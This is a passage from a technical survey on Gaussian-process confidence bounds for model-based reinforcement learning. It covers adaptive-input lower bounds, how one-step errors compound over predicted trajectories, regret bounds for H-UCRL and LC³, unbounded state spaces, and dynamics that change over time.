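Lattimore also simulated the construction in discrete time. In the simplest case, b_t is always 1 and the outputs are pure noise, so the true coefficient of a_t is zero. Over a thousand simulations of 100,000 steps each, the estimates of this coefficient clustered around 1. By Lattimore's theorem for the posterior mean, the expected ratio in the continuous-time version of this case is at least 9.6, whereas with fixed inputs it would be at most 1.

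In discrete time, the lower bound in *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021) covers linear models of fixed dimension. It could not settle the question, as Hu and Simchi-Levi explain, because √γ_n and √(d log n) then grow at the same rate. They closed the gap in November 2026. Their kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in a, which runs from −1 to 1, and a periodic kernel in an angle b. The true function is −Ba. The inputs pass twenty times through n/20 evenly spaced angles, while a depends on the noise in earlier outputs. At the point a = 1, b = 0, the error is at least a constant times

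(B + (R/√λ) √γ_n) σ_n

with probability at least 6/11, once n is large enough. In one version of this kernel γ_n grows like √n, so the multiplier has to grow like n^(1/4).

This rules out a polylogarithmic multiplier that is valid for every kernel and every way of choosing inputs. It does not show that Matérn or RBF kernels on their own need the factor √γ_n, and Hu and Simchi-Levi leave that question open. Both constructions also rely on a linear term and on inputs chosen to obscure its coefficient. A robot's controller does not choose inputs for that purpose, and a smaller multiplier might be enough for a particular algorithm, but the proof would have to use how that algorithm chooses its inputs.

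### Keeping the inputs independent of the noise

Bandit algorithms can avoid the extra factor by choosing where to observe without using the outputs. Iwazaki and Takeno (2025), in *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits*, study the rule of always observing where σ is largest. They show that once n is at least 6γ_n, the largest standard deviation left in the domain is at most 4√(λγ_n/n). This improves on the earlier bound for the same rule, √(C γ_n/n), when the noise is small.

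The inputs chosen by this rule are independent of the noise, so the multiplier for fixed inputs applies. For the linear kernel with λ = 0.01, R = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the error at any one input chosen beforehand is at most 0.21 with 95% probability. The adaptive bound limits the average error along the path to 0.73.

An engineer could use the rule for dynamics if a simulator or test rig can start each transition from any chosen state. Ordinary runs don't allow this, because each new state contains noise from the previous step. Data thinning, which Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2026) use for bandits with Gaussian noise, has the same problem. It separates the information used to choose inputs from the information used to build the error bound, but in a running system the unaltered noise still passes into the next input.

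### When the function is a draw from the GP

In the Bayesian setting, choosing inputs adaptively does not widen the error bound at a single input. Given the data, f(x) is normally distributed with mean μ_n(x) and standard deviation σ_n(x). This holds even if earlier outputs determined the inputs, as long as the choice used no other information about f. The error at any input determined by the data is therefore below 1.96 σ_n(x) with 95% probability.

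The expected absolute error is √(2/π) σ_n(x), or about 0.80 σ_n(x). With a model updated after every step, the expected total along the path is thus at most 0.80 √(C n γ_n), with only one factor of √γ_n. In the example with the linear kernel and λ = 1, the expected average error after 1,000 transitions is at most 0.14, compared with the frequentist bound of 1.16. (The first number bounds an expectation, and the second holds with 95% probability.)

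This does not contradict the lower bounds. Hu and Simchi-Levi tailor their inputs to one function, for which the usual interval fails more than half the time. That function has probability zero under a GP prior, and the failure rate averaged over all draws from the prior is still the one given by the normal distribution. Lattimore's function is random, but it is exactly zero with probability one half, so it is not drawn from the GP prior that the variance formula assumes.

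A uniform bound is necessary even when the model is frozen during a run. The data used to fit the model do not determine the states reached late in the run, because those states depend on parts of f that the data do not cover. A union bound over a grid adds a term of order √(d log n) to the multiplier and requires that the draws vary little between grid points. Flynn and colleagues note that one earlier analysis of GP dynamics required a kernel with four derivatives for this reason, which excludes the Matérn kernels with ν = 1/2 and ν = 3/2. Their own proof uses chaining, which adds up the variation over successively finer grids, and needs only Hölder continuity, which all the Matérn kernels satisfy.

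### Narrower multipliers

The earlier frequentist multiplier was far larger. Srinivas and colleagues proved a bound with multiplier √(2B² + 300 γ_n log³(n/δ)) for noise of absolute value at most √λ, as quoted by Chowdhury and Gopalan. The next table compares the multipliers for the linear kernel with d = 4, B = R = λ = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Setting | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive inputs, Srinivas and colleagues | 1,790 | 5,950 |
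| Adaptive inputs, Chowdhury and Gopalan | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Inputs fixed in advance, one x | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| f drawn from the GP, one x | 1.96 | 1.96 |

The simplest further improvement is to use the actual information gain of the visited inputs instead of γ_n. In *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression*, Flynn and Reeb (2024) go further by requiring that f's values at the visited inputs lie within a certain distance of the observed outputs and that its norm be at most B. The upper bound on f(x) is the largest value at x of any function that satisfies both constraints. Older methods enclose these functions in a single ellipsoid, which also contains functions that violate one of the constraints. Computing the new bound requires a search over one number for each x. Flynn and Reeb prove that it is always tighter than Chowdhury and Gopalan's, although the worst-case growth rate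 is the same.

The scale R can also be too conservative, because it has to cover occasional strong gusts even if most gusts are weak. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) proves an inequality for bounded noise that uses both the noise's actual variance at each input and its largest possible value.

For Matérn kernels, changing λ improves the growth rate itself. The general formula for β_n remains valid if the model assumes more noise than there is. In *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023) choose λ according to the kernel's smoothness and increase it with the amount of data. A larger λ reduces both γ_n and the factor R/√λ, but makes σ_n fall more slowly. Since γ_n ≈ (n/λ)^(d/(2ν+d)), these effects balance when λ grows like n^(d/(2ν+2d)). Then β_n stays bounded and the average error falls like n^(−ν/(2ν+2d)).

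This rate goes to zero for every ν > 0, whereas the bound with fixed λ required ν > d/2. For d = 4 and ν = 5/2, halving the error bound now takes about 37 times as much data instead of 262,144 times. This improvement does not conflict with the lower bound of Hu and Simchi-Levi, which holds λ fixed as n grows. However, λ no longer describes the real disturbances. In this example it grows like n^(4/13), which is about 70 at a million transitions, so the model gives each new observation much less weight than the actual noise justifies.

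## How one-step errors compound over a predicted trajectory

The error bounds so far apply to one step from a known state. To judge a policy, a planner has to predict a whole run, so it feeds each predicted state back into the model as the next input. An error in an early prediction shifts every later input, and the errors can grow from step to step.

### The error recursion

Fix a policy, so that the action depends only on the state, and write f(s) for the true mean of the next state under that policy. Let s_h be the true state after h steps and ŝ_h the predicted one, with the same starting state. To isolate the model's error, give both the same disturbances:

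s_{h+1} = f(s_h) + w_h and ŝ_{h+1} = μ(ŝ_h) + w_h.

The model stays frozen during the run, so its mean μ, its vector of standard deviations σ and its multiplier β need no index. Let e_h = ‖s_h − ŝ_h‖. The disturbances cancel, and adding and subtracting f(ŝ_h) gives

e_{h+1} ≤ ‖f(s_h) − f(ŝ_h)‖ + ‖f(ŝ_h) − μ(ŝ_h)‖ ≤ L e_h + β‖σ(ŝ_h)‖.

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of f under the policy: two states a small distance apart have next states at most L times as far apart. Applying the inequality H times gives

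e_H ≤ β Σ L^(H−1−i) ‖σ(ŝ_i)‖, with i running from 0 to H − 1.

Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the dynamics can multiply an existing error. If L = 1, the one-step errors add up. If L = 1.1, an error made in the first of 50 steps can grow by a factor of 107 by the last. An upright pendulum without feedback falls away from its balance point, so L is above 1 there. Feedback can bring L below 1, and if no one-step error exceeds ε, the total error then never exceeds ε/(1 − L).

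This form of the recursion contains β only once. If L is known, a planner can evaluate the recursion for a given policy by simulating runs with the model and recording σ at each step.

### Why the multiplier enters at every step

A guarantee that holds before any data arrive requires an upper bound on the sum of the predictive standard deviations σ. The information gain bounds this sum only at the true states, but the error recursion uses σ at the predicted states, which the system may never visit.

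To connect the two, we need to know how fast σ can change between nearby inputs. For a single output, σ(x) is the standard deviation of f(x), given the data. Two standard deviations differ by at most the standard deviation of the difference f(x) − f(x′), and data can only reduce that, so

|σ(x) − σ(x′)| ≤ √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′)).

For the RBF kernel the right-hand side is at most ‖x − x′‖/ℓ. For a Matérn kernel with ν > 1 it is at most √(ν/(ν−1)) times that, and for ν ≤ 1 the argument gives no finite Lipschitz constant. Let L_σ be the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector σ under the policy. Then ‖σ(ŝ_h)‖ ≤ ‖σ(s_h)‖ + L_σ e_h, and the recursion becomes

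e_{h+1} ≤ (L + βL_σ) e_h + β‖σ(s_h)‖,

e_H ≤ β Σ (L + βL_σ)^(H−1−i) ‖σ(s_i)‖.

Now β multiplies the earlier error at every step, so the largest term contains β^H. Since β grows like √γ_n, β^H grows like γ_n^(H/2).

Suppose L = L_σ = 1 and β = 6.5. If ‖σ‖ = 0.001 at every predicted state, the error after ten steps is at most 0.065. If ‖σ‖ = 0.001 at every true state instead, the bound is 0.42 after three steps and 563,000 after ten. The error cannot be that large, because σ never exceeds 1 for any output. With one output, the original recursion therefore limits the error after ten steps to 65, but more data does not lower that limit. To bring the true-state bound below 1 at 50 steps, the standard deviations along the true path would have to be around 10⁻⁴⁴. With λ = 1, reaching that at even a single input takes more than 10⁸⁷ observations.

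Comparing f with μ at the true states doesn't avoid the problem, because the second part of the error is then ‖μ(s_h) − μ(ŝ_h)‖, which depends on the slope of μ. The confidence bound only guarantees that the RKHS norm of μ − f is at most β, so the slope of μ can exceed that of f by about βL_σ.

The growth factor L + βL_σ is a worst case. Where the data determine the slope of f as well as its values, σ changes much more slowly than L_σ allows, and the actual factor is close to L. A bound still needs the larger factor if it has to hold for every possible path.

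### Optimistic planning with H-UCRL

Curi and colleagues prove a regret bound for hallucinated upper-confidence reinforcement learning (H-UCRL). Before each run, the algorithm plans optimistically by searching for the policy and model that together give the highest predicted reward, where the model may be any function within βσ of the mean prediction. If the prediction is right, the run earns a high reward; otherwise, the run usually passes through states where the model was uncertain, and the new data correct the model.

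Searching over all such models is intractable in general. H-UCRL instead writes each of them as

f̃(s, a) = μ(s, a) + β σ(s, a) η(s, a),

where the product is taken coordinate by coordinate and each coordinate of η lies between −1 and 1. The planner treats η as extra control inputs, and an ordinary planning method can then choose the real and the "hallucinated" inputs together. For the pendulum, the number of control inputs rises from one to four.

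The regret bound follows in four steps:

1. With high probability, the true f is one of the allowed models. The optimistic prediction for the chosen policy is therefore at least as high as the true reward of the best policy.
2. The regret in one run is then at most the predicted reward minus the true reward of the same policy. If the reward has Lipschitz constant L_r, this is at most L_r times the expected sum of the errors e_h.
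3. The optimistic model can differ from f by 2βσ, so the growth factor is G = L + 2βL_σ. The sum of the errors in a run is at most 2βHG^(H−1) times the sum of ‖σ(s_i)‖ over its true states.
4. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of ‖σ‖ over all runs by √(NH·M_N), where M_N is the model complexity, the largest sum of ‖σ‖² that N runs could produce.

Curi and colleagues state the result as

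regret ≤ O(L_σ^H β^H √(N H³ M_N)).

For independent GPs, M_N ≤ C p H γ_N. The factor β^H contributes γ_N^(H/2) and M_N contributes another √γ_N, so for a fixed horizon H the bound is of order γ_N^((H+1)/2) √N.

The regret per run falls to zero if γ^((H+1)/2) grows more slowly than √N. Polylogarithmic growth in γ matters in dynamics mainly because any fixed power of log N grows more slowly than √N, so the linear and RBF kernels meet this condition for every horizon H.

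Curi and colleagues print an order for the RBF kernel that raises a single logarithm to the power (H+1)/2, but a single logarithm is the growth rate for the linear kernel. The RBF rate is (log n)^(d+1) up to a factor of log log n, so the exponent of the logarithm should be (d+1)(H+1)/2. With d = 4 and H = 50, it is 127.5 instead of 25.5.

They describe the factor (L_σβ)^H as a drawback of making the algorithm practical. If the planner considered only models with Lipschitz constant L, the growth factor G would shrink to L and β would appear once. Chowdhury and Gopalan's earlier algorithm uses a restriction like this, but nobody knows how to carry out the search over such models, and the learner would have to know L in advance.

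In simulation, H-UCRL did best when rewards were sparse. Curi and colleagues compared it with greedy planning, which averages over the model's uncertainty as PILCO does, and with Thompson sampling, which plans with one randomly drawn model. One task was to swing up a pendulum, with a reward only near the upright position and a penalty for using torque. Small movements are then penalized without earning a reward, so staying still is locally the best policy. Without the penalty, all three methods learned the task. With a penalty weight of 0.1, greedy planning succeeded only sometimes, and at 0.2 only H-UCRL succeeded. On two robot-arm tasks with quadratic rewards, the three methods performed equally well, but H-UCRL did better on a sparse version of one of them and on a running robot, the Half-Cheetah. Apart from some pendulum runs with GPs, the models were ensembles of neural networks, which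 the GP bound does not cover.

### How smooth a Matérn kernel has to be

Other analyses obtain lower powers of γ under stronger assumptions. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, prove a bound of order γ√N assuming Gaussian noise. Flynn and colleagues obtain a bound of order √(γN) by also assuming that f is drawn from the GP.

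If γ grows like n^a and the regret bound is of order γ^q √N, the regret per run falls to zero when aq < ½. For a Matérn kernel, a = d/(2ν + d), so the condition is ν > d(q − ½).

| Order of the bound | Condition on ν | With d = 4, H = 50 | Growth for ν = 5/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ^((H+1)/2) √N (Curi and colleagues) | ν > Hd/2 | ν > 100 | N^11.8 |
| γ√N (Kakade and colleagues) | ν > d/2 | ν > 2 | N^0.94 |
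| √(γN) (Flynn and colleagues) | any ν > 0 | any ν > 0 | N^0.72 |

Total regret can't grow faster than N when rewards are bounded, so a bound of N^11.8 is uninformative. The requirement ν > Hd/2 also depends on the time step, since recording the same motion at twice the rate doubles H and therefore the required smoothness. Counting the pendulum's inputs as three-dimensional lowers the threshold for 50 steps only from 100 to 75, and a Matérn kernel with ν above 75 is practically the same as an RBF kernel.

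But the threshold Hd/2 assumes a fixed λ. If λ grows with the amount of data, as Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas propose, β stays bounded. G then stays bounded too, so G^H becomes a constant, though one that still grows exponentially with H. The regret per run goes to zero like n^(−ν/(2ν+2d)) for every ν > 1, even if the noise isn't Gaussian. Polylogarithmic growth is therefore sufficient for long horizons but not necessary.

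### Comparing distributions instead of states

Kakade and colleagues avoid the power of H. Their algorithm, LC³, is also optimistic, but its analysis compares the probability distributions of the next state instead of following two separate trajectories. These distributions overlap heavily if the model's error is small relative to the noise.

The change-of-measure lemma makes this precise. Let E₁ and E₂ be expectations under two Gaussians with means m₁ and m₂ and the same covariance λI. For any non-negative function g,

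E₁[g] − E₂[g] ≤ min(‖m₁ − m₂‖/√λ, 1) · √(E₁[g²]).

The proof writes the left-hand side as E₁[g · (1 − p₂/p₁)], where p₁ and p₂ are the two densities, and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The remaining factor is the square root of the chi-squared distance between the Gaussians, exp(‖m₁ − m₂‖²/λ) − 1. (The printed statement of this distance has 2λ in place of λ, although its own proof arrives at λ. With the correct value, the printed argument loses a factor of about 1.2. The lemma is still true as stated, because g is non-negative and only places where p₁ exceeds p₂ can make the left-hand side larger.)

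To apply the lemma to a whole run, replace the true dynamics by the model one step at a time. Let V_{h+1}(s) be the reward that the model predicts from state s after step h. The predicted reward minus the true reward is then the sum, over all steps h, of

E[ V_{h+1}(next state under the model) − V_{h+1}(next state under f) ],

where both next states start from the same true state s_h. Their means differ by at most 2β‖σ(s_h)‖. The lemma turns this into a difference in expected reward of at most 2β‖σ(s_h)‖/√λ times the size of V. Since σ appears only at true states, the information gain controls it directly. The errors add up instead of multiplying, and neither L nor L_σ appears.

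Kakade and colleagues work with costs that may be unbounded, which makes their version more delicate. It bounds the difference by

√(H · V) · √( E Σ min(‖f(s_h) − f̃(s_h)‖²/λ, 1) ),

where V is now the expected square of the total cost under the true system. Because V refers only to the starting state, the result also covers linear systems with quadratic costs.

When the total reward lies between 0 and H, there is a shorter route. The relative entropy between the true and the predicted distribution of whole runs is the expected sum of ‖f(s_h) − f̃(s_h)‖²/(2λ). Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by the root of half the relative entropy, then gives a difference in reward of at most

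(H/2) √( E Σ ‖f(s_h) − f̃(s_h)‖²/λ ).

For example, with λ = 0.01 and a model that is off by 0.01 at each of 50 steps, the predicted reward is wrong by at most 35% of the maximum.

The regret theorem for LC³ bounds the expected regret by

20 √(γ(γ + p + log N + H)) · √(V_max H N),

where V_max is the largest value of V for any policy, and γ is an expected information gain without the factor ½. For a fixed horizon this is of order γ√N. *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* (2023) adapts the proof to give a bound with high probability when costs are bounded. The theorem assumes that someone can solve the optimistic planning problem, which is NP-hard in general.

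### Noise that is not Gaussian

The lemma can fail completely for non-Gaussian noise, even if its tails are as light as a Gaussian's. Suppose each gust shifts the next state by +0.1 or −0.1, with equal probability, and the model's mean is off by 0.001. The true system and the model then have no possible next state in common. If g is 1 at the two true outcomes and 0 elsewhere, its expectations under the two differ by 1, but the Gaussian formula would bound the difference by 0.01.

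For this reason, Sukhija and colleagues give two guarantees for their exploration algorithm, one with a factor β for Gaussian noise and one with β^H for sub-Gaussian noise. As they point out, even linear systems can have trajectories that diverge exponentially. (They restate the lemma with an absolute value on the left, and in that form it is false when the means are far apart. Their objective is bounded, though, so they could apply the original lemma with the two Gaussians exchanged.)

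The noise need not be Gaussian, as long as shifting its distribution slightly moves little of the probability. If the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.001 moves only 0.5% of the probability. If rewards are bounded and the planner knows the noise distribution, replacing one step at a time then works as before, with a single factor of β.

The lemma also helps less when λ is small, because it measures the model's error in units of √λ, the noise standard deviation. For the linear pendulum model with λ = 0.01, the guaranteed upper bound on the average one-step error after a thousand runs of 200 steps was 0.86, or 8.6 noise standard deviations. The minimum in the lemma is already 1 at much smaller errors, so the bound on the reward is trivial. The lemma gives no useful bound for a system without noise.

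### From the limit to a finite number of runs

A regret bound that grows more slowly than N shows that the regret per run eventually falls below any chosen tolerance. It may take far too many runs to be of use. With all constants set to one, d = 4, H = 50 and an RBF kernel growing like (log N)⁵, the factor in front of √N falls below √N at these points:

| Order of the bound | Factor in front of √N | Falls below √N at about |
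|---|---|---|
| γ^((H+1)/2) √N | (log N)^127.5 | N = 10^838 |
| γ√N | (log N)^5 | N = 3 × 10^15 |
| √(γN) | (log N)^2.5 | N = 330,000 |

Before that point, the bound is weaker than the trivial bound that no run can lose more than its whole reward. Including the log log factor in the RBF rate moves the crossing in the top row from 10^838 to about 10^630 runs, and the single logarithm that Curi and colleagues print would move it to 10^125. Planning only five steps ahead still leaves the crossing near 10^65. With the growing noise variance, the crossing at 50 steps comes earlier. If β stays at 2 and L = L_σ = 1, then G = 5, and √N overtakes G^49 at around 10^68 runs.

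These calculations set constants to one, but for the linear pendulum model we can include most of them. We use λ = 0.01, R = 0.1, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and L = L_σ = L_r = 1, with runs of 50 steps that each have a total reward between 0 and 50. The H-UCRL argument then guarantees a regret below the maximum only after roughly 10^200 runs. For the same model and optimistic planner, the relative entropy argument guarantees this after about 34 million runs, or 2.7 years of uninterrupted motion at 20 transitions per second.

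So with Gaussian noise the number is much smaller but still impractically large, even for the kernel with the slowest growth. The simulated robots of Curi and colleagues had only 50 runs for the arm tasks and 250 for the Half-Cheetah, and the bound can't explain why they learned so quickly.

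## When information gain grows linearly: unbounded states and changing systems

The growth rates for the RBF and Matérn kernels hold only for inputs in a bounded region. On an unbounded domain, a path can keep moving to places that are far from all earlier ones. The kernel matrix is then close to the identity, each transition carries almost as much information as the very first, and

γ_n = (n/2) log(1 + 1/λ).

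With λ = 0.01, the information gain grows by 2.31 nats per transition indefinitely, so the bound on the sum of variances is uninformative, as it was for uncorrelated inputs.

Gaussian disturbances make the set of possible states unbounded, since a disturbance of any size has some probability. A theorem that assumes both Gaussian noise and a bounded state space therefore has contradictory assumptions. Flynn and colleagues find this problem in Chowdhury and Gopalan's regret bounds for dynamics. Unbounded states cause a different problem in Kakade and colleagues' analysis of LC³. Their expected information gain includes runs that stray arbitrarily far, so bounds for bounded domains don't apply to it, and they give explicit rates only for kernels with finitely many features.

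Very large disturbances are rare, however. If the disturbance has variance 0.01 in each of the pendulum's three state coordinates, then with 95% probability no disturbance vector in a million transitions is longer than 0.61. We still have to show that the dynamics don't amplify these disturbances enough to drive the state far away.

### Keeping the state in a ball

Curi and colleagues extend their regret bound to unbounded states by assuming that f has Lipschitz constant L under the policy. Let D_h be the distance between the state after h steps and the starting state. Suppose that f moves the starting state by at most B₀ in one step, and that no disturbance is longer than W. Then

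D_{h+1} ≤ L D_h + B₀ + W, so D_H ≤ (B₀ + W)(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)).

W grows only like √log n, but if L is above 1 the last factor grows exponentially with the horizon. For L = 1.1 and H = 50 it is 1,164, so the ball has a radius of about 700 even if B₀ = 0. (Flynn and colleagues describe this radius as exponential in the total number of steps. Each run starts afresh, though, so the exponent is the length of one run.)

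Curi and colleagues took this route to avoid assuming that f is bounded, which is false for linear systems. For RBF and Matérn kernels, their other assumptions already imply that f is bounded. A function with RKHS norm at most B has absolute value at most B when k(x, x) ≤ 1. With p state coordinates, every state after the first is therefore within B√p + W of the origin, wherever the previous state was. For the pendulum with B = 1, this radius is 2.34. If the GP instead models the change in state, as in PILCO, the state can move that far at every step, and the radius grows linearly with H.

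This shortcut isn't available in the Bayesian setting, because a function drawn from the GP has no norm bound. The function also has no upper limit over the whole space, because its values at distant inputs are nearly independent normal variables, and infinitely many of them will include arbitrarily large values.

### The recursive argument

Flynn and colleagues solve this with the Borell–Tsirelson–Ibragimov–Sudakov inequality, which concerns the maximum of a random Gaussian function over a region. The maximum exceeds its average by more than u with probability at most exp(−u²/(2v)), where v is the largest variance at any single point. So the maximum over infinitely many points has tails as light as those of one normal variable. The average maximum grows slowly as the region expands. A ball of radius R in d dimensions contains on the order of R^d nearly independent values, so the average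 maximum grows like √(d log R).

The proof applies this once for every step of a run:

1. The starting state is Gaussian, so it is within some radius R₁ of the origin with high probability.
2. If the state at step h − 1 is within R_{h−1}, the next state is no longer than the maximum of ‖f‖ over that ball (extended by the possible actions) plus the disturbance. Both have light tails, so one can choose R_h to make the probability of exceeding it at most 2/n².
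3. The first state to exceed its limit must follow a state that was within its own. Adding up the probabilities over all n transitions therefore covers every way to fail, and the total is at most 2/n.
4. The required R_h grows only like the square root of log n + d log R_{h−1}. Even if R_{h−1} were as large as n, R_h would be only a multiple of √(d log n), so the radii never build up over a run.

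The learner chooses its policy from data about f, so the value of f at a visited input is not simply a fresh normal variable. Step 2 therefore uses the maximum over the whole ball. This covers any choice of input, so the result holds for every algorithm.

| Assumption about f | Growth of the radius with n | Growth with H |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant L > 1 (Curi and colleagues) | √log n | L^H |
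| RKHS norm at most B, with k(x, x) ≤ 1 | √log n | none |
| Drawn from a GP with a bounded kernel (Flynn and colleagues) | √log n | none |

The explicit constant in the recursive argument is large. For four inputs, an RBF kernel with lengthscale 1, torques up to 2 and a million transitions, the formula gives a radius of about 1,350, which is larger than the radius of 700 from the Lipschitz argument at 50 steps. But at 200 steps the Lipschitz radius is more than a billion, while the recursive radius is still about 1,350.

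The recursion fails for the linear kernel because the maximum of a linear function over a ball is proportional to the ball's radius, so each step can multiply the radius by a fixed factor. Flynn and colleagues expect that a comparable result would require restricting the learner to policies that stabilise the system.

### What a growing radius costs

For the RBF kernel, γ_n grows at most in proportion to the volume of the domain, measured in lengthscales. The actions stay bounded, so the volume grows like R^p. If R is proportional to √log n, this adds a factor of (log n)^(p/2), and the growth is still polylogarithmic. For the pendulum, the factor is about 51 at a million transitions.

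For the Matérn kernel, the bound contains R^(2νd/(2ν+d)), so the same radius adds a factor of (log n)^(νd/(2ν+d)). With d = 4 and ν = 5/2, this factor is about 18 at a million transitions, while the power of n remains 4/9. The regret bound of Flynn and colleagues therefore has the same power of n as on a bounded domain.

Curi and colleagues likewise conclude that the larger domain adds only a logarithmic factor. That is true as N grows with H fixed, but their constant contains the radius, which grows exponentially with H. In the example with L = 1.1 and 50 steps, the volume factor is 1,164³, or about 1.6 billion. Their regret bound then raises γ to the power (H + 1)/2.

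With a linear kernel, the radius R adds at most about d log R nats to γ_n for large R. But the constant C assumes a prior variance of at most 1, and the variance at the edge of the ball is R². We must therefore replace C with 2R²/log(1 + R²/λ), so the bound on the sum of variances still grows almost like R².

The average variance can also fall when the domain expands faster than √log n. If the radius grows like n^c in all d directions, the RBF bound on γ_n grows like n^(cd) up to logarithms, so the average variance still falls when cd < 1. *Sub-linear Regret Bounds for Bayesian Optimisation in Unknown Search Spaces* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that searches for a maximum whose location is unknown by enlarging the search region at a controlled rate, and its regret is still sublinear. The algorithm's designer can choose that rate, whereas in a running system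 the dynamics and the noise determine how far the state spreads.

### Steady drift

Information gain can also grow linearly when the state stays in a small region, if the system itself changes. Motors wear out and loads shift, so a transition recorded last month may say little about today's dynamics. Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, study a bandit problem in which the unknown function changes a little at every step:

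f_{t+1} = √(1 − ε) f_t + √ε g_{t+1},

where g_{t+1} is a fresh, independent draw from the same GP. This is equivalent to a fixed function with time as an additional input, whose kernel is the original one multiplied by (1 − ε)^(|t−t′|/2). Time never returns to an earlier value, so the inputs spread along an unbounded axis even when the pendulum hangs still.

If ε = λ = 0.01 and the same input is observed at every step, the standard deviation just before each observation levels off at 0.127, slightly above the noise standard deviation, instead of falling towards zero. Each observation adds 0.48 nats, so a thousand add about 480 nats, compared with 5.8 if the function did not change.

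When ε is much smaller than λ, the gain per step at a single input is close to ½√(ε/λ), so slowing the drift by a factor of 100 reduces this gain by a factor of about 10. For the RBF kernel, the maximum gain over all inputs also scales as √ε per step, up to logarithms, over periods long compared with the timescale of the drift. Mandl and Kekkonen (2026) prove the upper bound in *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration*, and the single-input example shows that the exponent ½ cannot be improved. For the Matérn kernel with ν > 2, their upper bound is of order ε^(4ν/(8ν+3d)), which is about ε^0.31 when d = 4 and ν = 5/2.

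The proof divides time into blocks of M steps, short enough that the function hardly changes within a block. The information gain of a block is at most γ_M, the maximum for a fixed function, plus a correction for the drift. Longer blocks reuse more data but need a larger correction. Bogunovic and colleagues used a correction of M³ε, which leads to a rate of ε^(1/3) for the RBF kernel. Mandl and Kekkonen reduce the correction to the order of εM²√γ_M/λ, which makes the best block length about 1/√ε.

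No algorithm can have sublinear regret under such drift, because the maximum keeps moving and its next location can't be predicted exactly. For sufficiently smooth kernels, Bogunovic and colleagues prove that the expected regret after T steps is at least of order εT, even for a learner that sees the whole function after each step.

Mandl and Kekkonen show that under steady drift the confidence multiplier can stay constant over time, because uncertainty grows again wherever the learner stops sampling. In their simulations, the best constant multiplier was about 1.5 at ε = 0.1 and 2.5 at ε = 0.001.

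The learner also has to give old data less weight. Bogunovic and colleagues tested this on temperature readings from an office, where the task was to keep finding the warmest of 46 sensors. GP-UCB using all the data did well at first but ended up barely better than picking sensors at random. Discarding all data at regular intervals worked better, and gradually reducing the weight of old data worked better still. In simulations with an incorrect ε, overestimating the drift hurt performance only slightly, but badly underestimating it hurt performance a lot.

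### Dynamics that change between runs

Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, bring these ideas to reinforcement learning. The dynamics stay fixed during a run but may change before the next. Each run's function f_k has RKHS norm at most B, and the total change is limited by a variation budget:

Σ ‖f_{k+1} − f_k‖ ≤ P_N,

where the norm is the RKHS norm, summed over the state coordinates. Since every f_k obeys the norm bound, the states also stay in a fixed ball up to √log n, for a kernel with k(x, x) ≤ 1. Iten and colleagues don't give such an argument themselves, although their noise is Gaussian.

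A model fitted to all past data can now be wrong and confident at once. Its prediction is a weighted sum of old outputs, Σ α_i y_i, and some of these came from a different function. Suppose the retained data consist of n′ transitions, and the function has changed by at most Δ in RKHS norm since the oldest of them. The identity σ² = b² + λ Σ α_i² and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limit the resulting error to

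Δ √(n′/λ) σ(x).

After 1,000 observations at one input with λ = 0.01, σ is 0.003, but this limit is Δ. The limit is about right because the prediction there is close to the average of the old outputs. The variance formula does not contain the outputs, so σ does not reflect the change.

Iten and colleagues compare two remedies. R-OMBRL empties the data set every m runs, and SW-OMBRL keeps only the latest m runs. Both plan with the mean model and add a bonus for passing through uncertain states. The regret, measured against the best policy for each run's own dynamics, is at most of order

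N √(γ_m³/m) + γ_m m^(3/2) P_N,

where γ_m is the maximum information gain of m runs, and the expression leaves out logarithms and the dependence on the run length. The left-hand term is the cost of learning from few data and falls as m increases. The other is the cost of stale data, which rises with m. Keeping everything means m = N, and the bound is then sublinear only if the dynamics do not change.

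With m proportional to γ_N^(1/4) √N, the bound becomes γ_N^(11/8) (1 + P_N) N^(3/4). For linear and RBF kernels, this is sublinear if the total change P_N grows like N^a with a < 1/4, or like log N, which Iten and colleagues give as an example. A learner that knows P_N in advance can improve the bound by choosing m near √(N/P_N). The bound is then of order P_N^(1/4) N^(3/4), up to powers of γ_N, and is sublinear if P_N grows like N^a with a < 1. If the dynamics change by a fixed amount before every run, P_N is proportional to N and the bound is linear.

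Matérn kernels must also satisfy ν > d, because the bound's learning term per run falls with m only if γ_m³ grows more slowly than m. With four inputs and ν = 5/2, no choice of m makes the bound sublinear, even if the total change is tiny.

In a pendulum experiment with GP models, Iten and colleagues gradually halved the maximum torque, starting after ten runs. A learner that kept all its data never adapted, and its regret grew linearly, while R-OMBRL and SW-OMBRL recovered. The same pattern appeared with ensembles of neural networks on the pendulum and on seven more complex simulated systems, including the Half-Cheetah. All methods performed about equally well until the actuators began to weaken, after which the learner that kept all its data accumulated much more regret. In these tests, R-OMBRL and SW-OMBRL also periodically moved the network weights partway back to random values, so discarding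 data may not explain the whole difference.

R-OMBRL was also tested on a real radio-controlled car that had to rotate and park at a target. The best manoeuvre is a drift at full throttle and ordinary parking at lower throttle. The maximum throttle began to fall at run 14. By run 30, the car with R-OMBRL parked successfully, while the learner that kept all its data could not complete the task.

Iten and colleagues tuned the number of runs to keep for each simulated system, from 20 for the pendulum to 1,200 for a walking robot. In the simulations, actuator strength decayed towards a fixed minimum, so the total change stayed bounded however long the experiment ran. This is the easiest case for the regret bound, and they leave abrupt and cyclic changes to future work.

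## What the bounds guarantee for exploration, safety and reward

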